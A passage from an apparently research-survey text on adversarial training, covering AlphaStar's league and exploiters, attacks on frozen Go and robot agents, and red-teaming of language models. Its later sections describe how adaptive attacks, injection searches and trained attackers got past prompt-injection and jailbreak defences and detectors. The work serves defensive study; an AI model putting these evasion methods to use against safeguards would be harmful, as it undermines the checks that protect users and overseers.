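If there are no forgotten opponents or strong exploiters, the main agents spend the remaining 15 per cent of their matches on self-play. A main exploiter that wins less than 20 per cent of its matches plays half of them against saved main agents, which gives it wins to learn from.

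Matches against saved players do not use a plain average as fictitious play does. With hundreds of saved players, most of those matches would be against opponents that the agent already beats almost every time. The league instead chooses opponent *B* for agent *A* with a probability proportional to *f*(*x*), where *x* is the chance that *A* beats *B*. There are two versions of *f*:

*f*_hard(*x*) = (1 − *x*)^*p*, and *f*_var(*x*) = *x*(1 − *x*).

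The first rule favours opponents that the agent still loses to, and does so more strongly as *p* increases. The second favours opponents about as strong as the agent. The table shows how each rule would divide matches among four saved players, with *p* = 2.

| Chance of beating the opponent | Equal shares | *f*_hard | *f*_var |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 per cent | 25 per cent | under 0.1 per cent | 4 per cent |
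| 70 per cent | 25 per cent | 6 per cent | 46 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 25 per cent | 32 per cent | 46 per cent |
| 2 per cent | 25 per cent | 62 per cent | 4 per cent |

The usual rule is *f*_hard, which brings training closer to the minimax problem, where the agent is judged against its hardest opponent rather than the average one. Suppose a main agent beats 899 saved players 95 per cent of the time, but a single saved exploiter beats it 95 per cent of the time. With equal shares, the exploiter would get about 0.1 per cent of the matches, and the agent could keep losing to it with almost no effect on its average win rate. Under *f*_hard with *p* = 2, the exploiter would get 29 per cent. The league also keeps re-estimating the win rates, so an old opponent regains its share if the agent starts losing to it again.

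The rule *f*_var suits a player that would otherwise lose nearly every match. If *x* is the player's chance of winning, *x*(1 − *x*) is the variance of the result. The rule therefore favors the matches whose results vary most, and a learner needs that variation. The league uses it for main exploiters and struggling main agents.

### Why exploiters can be bad players

An exploiter only has to beat its target, and Vinyals and colleagues note that exploiters may quickly discover specialist strategies that are themselves easy to beat. For example, a surprise attack in the first minutes of a game may win against one main agent but lose to almost anyone who scouts for it. The attack is still worth finding, because the main agent then meets it in training and has to learn a defence. A single self-play agent has to be robust as well as find weaknesses, so it has a reason to avoid a risky strategy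 even when that strategy would expose one.

The results of matches between saved players fit this description. Counting only win rates of at least 70 per cent, the league contained about 3,000,000 three-way cycles that included at least one exploiter, and about 200 that involved only main agents. Part of the difference arises because there are many more ways to choose three players when exploiters are allowed. But if a quarter of the saved players were main agents, about one in 64 groups of three would contain only main agents, and if cycles were spread evenly, nearly 50,000 would be in those groups. Later main agents consistently beat earlier ones, so the cycles were mostly in matches involving exploiters.

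Vinyals and colleagues say they reset exploiters to increase diversity, although each reset discards skill. If an exploiter kept training after the main agent had learned to stop its surprise attack, its easiest next step would be a small variation on that attack. After a reset, it starts again from a network that can play a wide range of human strategies, so it can find a weakness elsewhere.

A newly reset main exploiter is also close to the fresh attacker used to estimate a best-response gap, except that its target keeps learning, so its results are open to the same doubt. Vinyals and colleagues found that main exploiters performed worse as training went on and took this as a sign that the main agents were becoming robust. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *TStarBot-X*, interpreted the same results as showing that exploiters could rarely catch up, and concluded that the computation spent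 on them should have gone elsewhere. A falling exploiter win rate is consistent with both readings.

Two other measurements are good evidence that the main agents did not go in circles. The main agents beat a growing share of 17 test opponents from outside the league, each trained to follow a strategy the researchers had chosen. And when Vinyals and colleagues computed an equilibrium over all the saved players at different points in training, it gave most of its weight to recent ones. One player created on day 20 entered the equilibrium immediately and dropped out five days later, when newer agents dominated it. These results are weaker evidence that few weaknesses remained, because the test opponents followed known strategies and were not trained to exploit the final agents.

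### What memory and exploiters each contributed

Vinyals and colleagues ran smaller experiments to separate the effects of the method's parts, using one map and only Protoss against Protoss. They rated the resulting agents on an Elo scale, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. They also recorded each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training, as a sign of forgetting. The first comparison included no exploiters.

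| Training opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46 |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69 |
| Past versions, hardest favoured | 1,273 | 70 |
| Half latest version, half past versions with the hardest favoured | 1,540 | 71 |

Training against a mix of the latest opponent and past versions gave the agent a rating only 21 points higher than plain self-play did, which predicts a win rate of about 51 per cent. But the self-play agent typically lost more often than not to at least one of its past versions, while the agent trained on the mix beat even its hardest past version about 70 per cent of the time. Training only on past versions prevented forgetting but made learning much slower. The agent needed to play the latest opponent to keep improving and past ones to avoid forgetting.

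Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating further, from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. The total gain of 284 points corresponds to a predicted win rate of about 67 per cent against the agent trained without exploiters. A separate score for the whole league, which compares the best mixtures of players that two leagues can field, rose from 6 per cent without exploiters to 35 per cent with main exploiters and 62 per cent with both kinds. These results may somewhat overstate the benefit of exploiters to the main agents' rating, because the opponents used to set the ratings included 20 early league exploiters from the full AlphaStar run. Agents that had trained against exploiters were better prepared for those opponents.

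Human data made a larger difference than either. Without it, the agent's rating was 149. Starting from the imitation network raised the rating to 1,020, penalising the agent for moving away from that network raised it to 1,400, and rewarding it for following strategies sampled from human games raised it to 1,540. The imitation network had learned many different strategies, so staying near it kept those strategies within reach, although a penalty tied to a fixed reference model can hold an attacker back in other cases. A league can improve and combine the strategies its members can find, but the members still need a way to find them.

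AlphaStar's final agents ranked above 99.8 per cent of active human players. They played anonymously, so their opponents could not study them, and Vinyals and colleagues say this evaluation did not directly measure how exploitable the agents would be in repeated play.

### How many opponents are enough?

A population has to be large enough to cover the cycles among its players, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that the size needed depends on how good the players are. They picture a game as a spinning top, where height is overall strength and width is the amount of cycling among players of similar strength. The top is widest near the middle. It narrows towards the strongest players, whose results depend more on skill than on style, and towards the weakest, because only a few strategies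 lose to everyone.

Their proof that long cycles exist relies on players using moves as a code. If two players can make enough moves before the result is settled, they can use those moves to tell each other who they are, then look up who is supposed to win and play accordingly. With *n* bits of such communication, any pattern of wins and losses among 2^*n* strategies is possible, including a single cycle through all of them. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, enough for any pattern among 47 strategies, while Go allows at least 1,000 bits and so contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Nobody trying to win would play like this, so the proof shows how long cycles among mediocre strategies can be but doesn't show how often training would run into them.

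Czarnecki and colleagues connect width with population size by analysing a simplified game made of layers. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so cycles occur only within a layer. Training keeps a fixed number of strategies, and a new strategy must beat all of them before it replaces one. They prove that this training always progresses to higher layers if the population is at least as large as the widest layer it still has to pass through.

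To see why, suppose rock-paper-scissors has a fourth move, dynamite, that beats the other three. A population of one can cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back without ever trying dynamite, because each newcomer needs to beat only one opponent. If the population holds both rock and paper, scissors can't join because they lose to rock, and dynamite is the only newcomer that beats both. Two players are enough here, but the theorem requires three, the size of the layer, because it has to cover every possible pattern of wins within a layer.

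The result also explains why a good starting point saves effort. A player that begins with human strategies starts in a higher, narrower part of the top, which a smaller population can cover. But the theory cannot be used to calculate the required population size, because measuring the layers would mean searching the whole game, which would be enough to solve it directly.

Czarnecki and colleagues tested how population size affects progress in small games such as Connect Four and Go on a tiny board, using roughly 1,000 strategies for each. They started with the weakest strategies and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest strategy that beat the population on average, a deliberately pessimistic model of learning. Small populations cycled. Larger ones improved before getting stuck in cycles among stronger strategies, and above a critical size nearly all reached the strongest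 strategies. In the disc game, no population size stopped the cycling, because the cycles in that game do not shrink as strategies get stronger. In a purely transitive game, a single opponent was enough.

They also analysed the results of AlphaStar's 900 or so saved players and again found the shape of a spinning top, but they warn against taking this as the shape of StarCraft. The league's first players look as though they were trying to lose, because every later player trained to beat them and they never trained to defend themselves. Cycles then appear as the league adds exploiters, which are designed to create them. The researchers would expect a more even sample of weak strategies to show only the upper cone. A cross-play table from a red-teaming run would have the same bias. Early models would look weak partly because later ones had trained against them, even if the later ones were no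 better against anyone else.

### Making a league affordable

AlphaStar's league used 3,072 TPU cores and about 50,000 CPU cores. Han and colleagues at Tencent tried to reproduce the method with 144 GPUs, training only one race on one map and generating game data at about 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate. The version that followed AlphaStar's method closely kept improving, but in several attempts its main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, and the other agents in the league used few kinds of unit.

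They traced much of the trouble to the resets. They had less computation than AlphaStar, so giving an exploiter as many training steps would have taken more than ten days per round. With fewer steps, an exploiter could hardly catch up with the main agent, which had never stopped training, and the problem grew as the main agent improved. Their imitation network was also weaker than AlphaStar's, so each reset put an exploiter further behind. Resetting therefore works only if the exploiter can become strong enough to challenge the main agent again before its next reset.

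Han and colleagues replaced most resets with inheritance. At the start of each round, an exploiter continues from an earlier exploiter that beats the current main agent between 20 and 50 per cent of the time, choosing the one closest to 50. If none qualifies, it starts again from its original network. They also trained six more imitation networks, each on human games with a particular unit or strategy, and started different exploiters from them. In one-week comparisons, the resulting league used a wider range of units and produced stronger main agents than the copy of AlphaStar's league. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of inheritance from that of the specialised starting points, so the wider range of units may come more from the human strategies than from the exploiters' longer training.

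After 42 days of their 57-day run, they also began to penalise agents for moving away from their own previous saved version, after which the agents improved markedly faster. They argue that holding the main agent close to a weak imitation network had been slowing it down. The new penalty's reference point moves with the agent, much like the running average that Nowinowski and Krawiec used for image generators. The finished agents won 35 of 36 games against four expert players, two of them ranked Grandmaster.

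Giving each exploiter more information about its target can also save computation. *Minimax Exploiter* (Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues, 2024) uses the estimate that a trained player often contains of how well it is doing. At each step, the exploiter receives the game's reward minus a small multiple of the target's best estimate of its prospects. It therefore learns from every move that makes the target's position look worse, instead of waiting for the end of the match.

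In the sword-fighting game *For Honor*, a league with the new exploiters produced 16 in 100 hours that beat their frozen target at least 85 per cent of the time, while a league with ordinary exploiters produced 13. In a separate comparison, the main agent trained with the new exploiters won 80 per cent of 1,000 duels against the one trained with ordinary exploiters. Each agent came from the best of three runs, so the gap is less certain than it would normally be after that many duels.

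How well the method works depends on how much weight the exploiter gives the target's estimates. In Connect Four, where the target could look only three moves ahead, an exploiter that relied entirely on those estimates lost most of its games, while one that gave them a small weight learned faster than usual. A developer who owns the defender could similarly give an attacker partial credit for lowering the defender's probability of refusing, with the usual risk that the attacker learns to do only that.

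*A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023) changes the exploiters' task by giving each one a goal to pursue. It reports that these exploiters are much better than AlphaStar's at finding weaknesses in the main agent and the league.

Liu and colleagues reduce the amount of training the population itself needs. In ordinary PSRO, each new network learns the game's basic skills from the beginning, which takes longer as its opponents get better, and training may stop before the network is close to a best response. Their method stores the whole population in one network. An extra input specifies which mixture of opponents to play against, so all the players share basic skills and keep improving together. They report that the method found ways to exploit strong opponents that comparable methods could not find. Sharing weights might be a drawback for red teaming,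 because in the model of Durr and colleagues, coupling between a generator's outputs makes them collapse together.

### Several adversaries against one agent

In these games a player usually both attacks and defends. Robust reinforcement learning is closer to red teaming because it gives the two roles to different agents. One agent learns a task, such as making a simulated robot walk, while an adversary learns to disturb it, for example by pushing the robot. The aim is an agent that copes with conditions it did not meet in training.

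Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020), found that training against a single adversary did not reliably make an agent robust. The agent adapted to that adversary's disturbances, and new adversaries could easily exploit it. When they instead trained several adversaries from different random starting points and drew one at random for each episode, the agent became more robust and coped better with changes in the simulated physics. It did about as well as agents trained with domain randomisation, an established method that varies the physics at random during training.

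This suggests that even a small population without any memory can help, and that the two sides need not be playing the same game. The adversaries were not rewarded for being different; they only started from different points and trained separately. That may work less well for language-model attackers, which usually start from the same pretrained model and could all find the same easy attack. If the total number of training episodes stays the same, each of five adversaries also gets only a fifth of the practice a single one would, so the group can be more varied while each member is weaker.

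### Conditions that red teaming lacks

The rules of StarCraft determine who won, but in red teaming a judge model decides, and it makes mistakes. The league's way of choosing opponents would magnify those mistakes. In the example with 900 saved players, the one exploiter that kept winning played in 29 per cent of the matches. A saved attacker that kept fooling the judge would get the same share, and the defender would spend those matches learning to satisfy the judge. A developer would have to check an attacker's successes by some other means before giving it more matches.

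It is also easier to run many matches in games. AlphaStar ran 16,000 at once for each learning agent, and Han and colleagues played around 4 million test matches to compare half of their saved players. Testing 100 attackers against 100 defenders on 320 requests would take 3.2 million attacks, each with a reply and a judgement. That is feasible for single messages, but much less feasible when the defender is an agent that takes many steps to read files and use tools. Red teams will therefore have rougher estimates of who beats whom, and both *f*_hard and the equilibrium in PSRO depend on those estimates.

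The rules of a game stay fixed while its players train, but a developer may give the defender new tools or change what it is allowed to do. Either change can make old results out of date. An attack that failed last month may work through a new tool, and one that succeeded may have led the defender to do something that is now allowed. Saved attackers are still useful after such a change, but the developer has to test them again.

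An AlphaStar agent that learned to beat an exploiter could pass that skill on by serving as an opponent, but in red teaming a better defender doesn't supply a new attack. Red teaming therefore needs separate populations of attackers and defenders, and the theory of Balduzzi and of Czarnecki and their colleagues, which assumes equal roles, applies only indirectly. The unequal roles matter most when the developer uses the result. Fictitious play and PSRO are designed to find a good mixture of players rather than a good individual. A developer can use a mixture of attackers by running all of them in every test, but normally wants to release one defender. The main agents in StarCraft didn't need a mixture because the strongest of them rarely formed cycles. If resisting one kind of attack makes a language model more vulnerable to another, there may be no single defender as safe as the mixture.

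## Does a model that survives its training partner survive a fresh adversary?

AlphaStar's exploiters trained against main agents that kept learning. A developer can instead freeze the finished model and train a new attacker against it, so the attacker can practise on an unchanging opponent for as long as the developer funds the training. Researchers have run this test on simulated robots, Go programs and language models. The new attacker has usually won, often after a small fraction of its opponent's training. These results are the most direct evidence of what a model's training partners missed, but they are less informative about whether those partners were getting weaker.

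### Beaten by an opponent that lies down

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, attacked players that other researchers had trained for two-player games between simulated robots. In one game, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The players had trained in pairs for 680 million to 1,360 million time steps against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents, so they already had the protection that historical opponents give. Gleave and colleagues froze each player and trained a new opponent against it for 20 million steps, rewarding the new opponent only for winning.

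The new blocker beat the runner in 86 per cent of games, while the blocker that had trained alongside the runner won 47 per cent. The new blocker won without ever standing up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without any contact.

To test whether the blocker won by confusing the runner, Gleave and colleagues blinded the runner by fixing its reading of the blocker's position at a typical starting value. The blind runner won 99 per cent of its games against the new blocker, though it lost 78 per cent against the ordinary one. Opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1 per cent of games, so the falls came from particular postures that training had found, not from odd behaviour alone.

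The attack worked better in some settings than in others. In sumo wrestling, where an attacker that falls loses at once, it did worse than ordinary opponents against two of the three human-shaped players. It also did poorly against four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a four-legged attacker has less influence over what its opponent observes, because its joint positions supply 15 of the observed numbers, compared with 24 for a human-shaped attacker.

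Training the runner against the new blocker cut that blocker's win rate to about 10 per cent. Gleave and colleagues then froze the retrained runner and repeated the attack. The next blocker won at least as often as the first had, this time by lying where the runner would trip over it. The later blockers also beat the original runner, so it probably had the tripping weakness from the start.

### A blind spot in a superhuman Go program

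Those robots were not especially skilled, so their weaknesses might have disappeared with better training. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned mainly by playing itself and chooses moves by combining a neural network with search. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move.

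The attacker began as a random network, which would normally lose every game to KataGo. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it first against early saved versions of KataGo playing without search. As its win rate rose, they moved it to stronger versions and then gave KataGo more search. This gave the attacker the early wins that the chess program of Timbers and colleagues never got. The attacker could also query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but had no access to the weights.

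A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first successful attacker won by inducing KataGo to pass while it was behind under the scoring rules in use. The attacker was trained with 0.13 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

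A second attacker, trained against a patched version of KataGo, found a more serious weakness. It lures KataGo into building a large connected group of stones that closes into a ring, then captures the group by filling every empty point next to it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

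This "cyclic" attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent as much compute as training KataGo.

The attacker beats KataGo but is otherwise a bad Go player. It loses to amateurs, who lose to professionals, who lose to KataGo. This cycle cannot occur in the layered game that Czarnecki and colleagues analysed, where higher layers always win. A training partner that improves by becoming a better all-round player may therefore never find the weakness that this attacker exploits.

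People can exploit the weakness too. A Go expert who co-wrote the paper learned the method from the attacker's game records and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot nine free stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions with a cyclic attack under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new network at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then gave the attacker about 50 per cent more training, and it won 47 per cent of 400 games at 4,096 visits with a variant of the same attack.

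### Three defences

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether three more thorough defences would hold. The first was KataGo's own training, which by then had run for more than a year with a growing collection of cyclic positions.

The second defence was close to co-training. Tseng and colleagues trained the defender against a frozen attacker, then trained the attacker against the frozen defender, and repeated this for nine rounds. The defender played 18 per cent of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its skill at ordinary Go. For the third defence, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, in case the type of network caused the blind spot.

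New attackers beat all three. In the table, compute is the attacker's total training compute as a percentage of the defender's.

| Frozen defender | New attacker | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's compute, per cent | Attacker's wins, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Non-cyclic ("gift") | 512 | 6 | 91 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 13 | 65 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 9 | 75 |
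| KataGo, May 2024 | Same as above | 65,536 | 9 | 56 |
| Ninth-round defender | Ninth-round attacker | 4,096 | 26 | 59 |
| Ninth-round defender | Same as above | 65,536 | 26 | 42 |
| Ninth-round defender | Restarted from an early attacker | 512 | 5 | 81 |
| Transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 467 | 78 |

The attack in the last row looks compute-intensive mainly because the transformer's own training was short. Adapting the existing cyclic attacker to the transformer took about 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 to train the transformer itself.

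The "gift" attacker found a different kind of mistake, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. All the others in the table won by capturing rings of slightly different shapes. These differences hardly matter to a person, and a beginner can avoid the trick after one explanation. The networks seem to have learned to handle the shapes that appeared in training without learning the general rule.

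Hardening also left the defender weaker than the original KataGo, which beat the ninth-round defender in 66 per cent of games with both sides at 4,096 visits. Finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the defender to resist them. Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for ways to generate varied attacks with less compute, or using population methods such as PSRO.

The newest KataGo network they attacked dates from May 2024, so their results don't cover its training since then. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a different design, which mixes convolutional and transformer layers, cut the cyclic attacker's average success rate from 70.44 to 23.91 per cent. But the test used an existing attacker, and KataGo's patch also looked successful until someone retrained the attacker against it.

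The Go champion Ke Jie thinks the top programs still have this weakness. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), he told a livestream audience in August 2026 that people can beat them by deliberately playing chaotic, foolish-looking moves. His remark wasn't a test, and it doesn't show which current networks are vulnerable.

### Language-model defences under attack

The largest test of this kind on language models is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which covers twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. For each defence, the researchers chose a method from four types of attack: gradient-based search, an attacker trained with reinforcement learning, a genetic algorithm whose mutations a language model proposes, and human attackers. They got past most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time, although most of the original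 papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

| Type of defence | Examples | Success of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions added to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95 per cent for each |
| Training on collected or generated attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96 to 100 per cent |
| Separate detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Over 90 per cent for three, 71 per cent for PIGuard |
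| Tests that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case; 76 per cent for MELON, or 95 with full knowledge of it |

These rates come from different benchmarks, so comparing them doesn't show which defence is stronger. The new attacks also differed from a fixed list in two ways: they adapted to the defence, and they involved far more attempts. MetaSecAlign's rate rose from 2 per cent on a benchmark's fixed injections to 96 per cent under search, and extra attempts alone would probably have produced some of that rise. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of compute, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all.

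Data Sentinel is the most relevant case for co-training, because most of the other defences were trained on attacks prepared beforehand or were not trained against attacks at all. It instructs a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text under inspection. If the detector fails to repeat the key, it has probably followed instructions in the text instead. Its developers trained the detector with a minimax objective so that it would cope with injections optimised to evade it. Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker that still evaded the detector, by redefining the task instead of openly replacing it. The target model then did the attacker's task about as accurately as it would have without any defence.

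One detector is a small sample, though Qi and colleagues also successfully attacked the defenders that Wen and colleagues had co-trained. Nasr and colleagues point out that in image recognition, adversarial training has given meaningful robustness only when the attacks are optimised inside the training loop, and that it protects only against the space of attacks used there. This is a reason to prefer co-training to training on a fixed collection of attacks, but also to expect that a new attacker will succeed if it searches where the training partner did not.

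Even these attackers missed attacks that people found. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the more than 500 participants in a competition collectively succeeded every time.

### Trained attackers against a search

An existing model can serve as a fresh attacker. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to improve prompt injections by trial and error. Gemini starts with injections from earlier work, is given the number of times each one succeeded, suggests why, and writes a new one. After six rounds, the method keeps the best of the new injections. Gemini is never told which defence it faces.

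Ma and colleagues compared this search with four earlier attacks, against ten defences protecting an agent based on GPT-4o-mini. They gave each attack the same number of tries against the target. PIGuard had blocked all of the benchmark's fixed injections, but the search succeeded against it in 28.0 per cent of cases, compared with 18.1 per cent for the best earlier attack. Against a filter called DataFilter, the search succeeded in 33.4 per cent of cases, compared with 5.7 per cent for the best earlier attack.

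Trained attackers need many tries to learn, so equal budgets put them at a disadvantage. Ma and colleagues therefore also trained two of them, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on their full published schedules. Both improved against nearly every defence, PISmith by a lot, but the search was still the strongest attack against eight defences.

This result doesn't show that training an attacker is worse than searching. PISmith trained on office tasks that weren't in the test, so it had to apply what it had learned to unfamiliar tasks, while the search worked directly on each injection target in the test. The search also used a leading commercial model, whereas the trained attackers had 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. A cheap search can still reveal a weakness that a trained attacker misses, so developers should use both to test a finished model.

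Some defences held up by restricting what an agent may do, for example by blocking a payment if the account number came from an untrusted document. Against Progent, which limits the agent's use of tools, the search succeeded in only 7.7 per cent of cases. These systems don't depend on recognising an attack, so rewording it helps the attacker less. But several of them stopped the agent from completing many ordinary tasks.

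### What a fresh attacker's success proves

A fresh attacker that succeeds where the training partner failed proves there was a best-response gap. Gleave and colleagues conclude that the robot runner and its old partner cannot have been at a Nash equilibrium of the whole game, since a new opponent could do better against the runner. The pair may still have been at a local equilibrium, where no small change would have helped either player. A new attacker that starts from random weights can learn a strategy far from that equilibrium, while a blocker that has already learned to stand and run is unlikely to discover the advantages of lying down.

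A fresh attacker can beat a frozen model even if the model's old training partner never weakened. Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training, and the side that had trained last usually beat the opponent it had just trained against. A test that freezes the model and trains a new attacker against it always lets the attacker train last, so the attacker would have an advantage even if both sides had been improving steadily.

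In the reverse test, KataGo's developers trained it against a fixed attack, and the attacker's wins fell to none out of 50, even though the attacker had lost no skill. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little effort compared with finding one, so a frozen player on either side is at a disadvantage.

Cross-play is needed to tell whether the partner was getting weaker, and the nine rounds provide it. Later attackers generally beat all the earlier defenders and, given at least 16 visits, later defenders beat all the earlier attackers. Both sides were improving, with no sign of cycling. Even so, the final defender, which lost only a few per cent of its games to the attackers it had trained against, lost 59 per cent at 4,096 visits to the next attacker, which had trained against it. Run A of the invented example shows the same pattern.

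In the same experiment, weak attackers made three defenders look stronger than they were. The attackers in rounds five, six and eight did relatively badly against their own defenders, so a developer who stopped after round eight could have reported that those defenders were robust. But the ninth attacker, which trained for longer, beat all three defenders even when they searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the three earlier attackers had probably got stuck during training.

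The choice of fresh attacker also matters. The attacker restarted from an early checkpoint won 81 per cent of games against the final defender at 512 visits, but only 4 per cent at 4,096 visits, where the ninth-round attacker won 59 per cent. A developer who tested only with the restarted attacker at the higher setting would have missed the weakness. These results suggest running both kinds of attacker, since a restart can find a new kind of attack and a continued attacker keeps its skill. They don't show that continuing an old attacker is better in general, because the ninth-round attacker had far more training.

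That 4 per cent is also evidence that the hardening helped. From the same early checkpoint, the original cyclic attacker quickly went on to beat the unhardened KataGo at high search settings, whereas the restarted attacker stopped improving. The nine rounds made the weakness harder to exploit when the defender used a lot of search, but did not remove it.

*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), a study of the card game Legends of Code and Magic, reports that agents closely matched in ordinary matches against each other were 28 points apart when each faced an opponent trained to exploit it. The size of the difference is uncertain because there was only one such run per agent.

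### Does it matter if ordinary users never find the weakness?

A developer could object that these attackers look for the worst case while ordinary users don't, and the evidence from games partly supports this. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo for years after its 2019 release, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited either weakness before they did. A comment on *Go has been un-solved* suggests that the cyclic weakness survived self-play because a simple but flawed rule for judging whether a group is safe would be right in more than 99.9 per cent of cases, so training would rarely penalize it. The robots' weaknesses were also hard to hit by accident, since random opponents in the blocking game almost never won.

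KataGo also remains extremely strong in normal play. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one in July 2026 (강, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, 2026). But he had a two-stone head start (羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026) and lost the first game badly. Someone who uses KataGo to analyse normal games has little reason to worry about rings.

The objection holds when nobody gains from making the model fail, the inputs resemble those in training, and a rare failure does little harm. The last condition can break down at scale. If one in a million ordinary requests triggered a failure, a service handling 100 million requests a day would fail about 100 times a day. That is tolerable if each failure is a poor Go move, but perhaps not if it is a mishandled payment.

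How often a failure happens in normal use is a poor guide to how often it will happen when someone is looking for the weakness. A weakness also has to be found only once before others can use it. After Wang and colleagues published the one they found, other players used it against several Go programs. Jailbreaks and prompt injections are deliberate by definition, and a released model, like the frozen players in these tests, stays fixed long enough for attackers to practise on it.

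A prompt injection can come during an ordinary task. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by how much the user left to the agent. Against PIGuard, their search succeeded in 17.3 per cent of cases when the request spelled out the action and all its details, and in 54.2 per cent when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said, such as working through a to-do list. The second figure rests on only 24 cases. An injection can look like another item on such a list, so the detector has no suspicious command to catch. Ma and colleagues argue that people usually delegate this loosely, which would make the weakness easiest to exploit in everyday work.

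## Should the adversary be the same model as the one it tests?

Newly trained attackers often find weaknesses that an attacker trained alongside the model missed, but each one needs its own training run. Having one model play both roles takes less training, and any gain in its general ability reaches the attacker and the defender at once. In practice, the defender has still become stronger than the attacker, even though the two are equal in size and knowledge.

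### One model in two roles

Self-RedTeam, the method in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trains a single set of weights as both attacker and defender. The model first plays the attacker, with instructions to rewrite a harmful or harmless request to make it harder to handle. It then answers the rewritten request as the defender, without seeing the attacker's private reasoning. A judge model decides whether the rewritten request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal.

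The defender gains reward for a harmless reply and loses it for a harmful one. It also gains reward for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses it for doing the opposite. The attacker receives the negative of these rewards. Both roles get a small reward for keeping to the required format, and the attacker gets an additional reward if a harmful request stays harmful or a harmless one stays harmless. Each update uses both roles' attempts, with rewards standardised separately for each role.

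The Self-RedTeam paper gives two reasons for using one model as both attacker and defender. Training two models would need about twice the memory, or a more complicated set-up. A model that attacks itself should also find its own blind spots, instead of adapting to the habits of an outside attacker.

The table gives attack success rates for their largest model, Qwen2.5-14B. Both trained versions also practised on ordinary requests to preserve their general usefulness.

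| Attack success, per cent | WildJailbreak | WildGuardTest | HarmBench | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.2 | 16.9 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Defender trained on fixed prompts | 50.5 | 12.2 | 8.4 | 10.4 |
| Self-RedTeam | 37.2 | 8.0 | 6.4 | 10.6 |

On WildJailbreak, Self-RedTeam beat training on fixed prompts for all five models tested. On DAN, the two methods were within one percentage point of each other for four of the five. Training started from WildJailbreak requests, so the gain may be largest on attacks close to the training data. Self-play also gave the defender about 50 per cent more training examples.

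The shared model's attacks were more varied than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. The researchers had GPT-4o sort about 250 attacks from each into 35 strategies. The most common strategy accounted for 86.3 per cent of the fixed-defender attacker's attacks, but only 29.8 per cent of the shared model's. The effective number of strategies, 2^*H*, where *H* is the entropy of the mix in bits, was 1.9 for the fixed-defender attacker and 4.6 for the shared model. When the researchers counted only rewrites of harmless requests, the gap was smaller, at about 3.3 against 4.9.

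All these comparisons are between training both roles and training only one. They are evidence for co-training, but they can't show whether the roles should share weights, because the researchers did not train a separate attacker and defender together. Sharing weights also did not keep the two roles evenly matched. The attacker's success declined during training, and the share of harmless replies settled near 100 per cent.

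### What the safety theorem requires

The theoretical case for Self-RedTeam uses a simplified game. The defender earns −1 for an unsafe reply and between 0 and 1 for a safe one. Refusing always earns at least 0. Under these assumptions, a defender at a Nash equilibrium answers every prompt safely.

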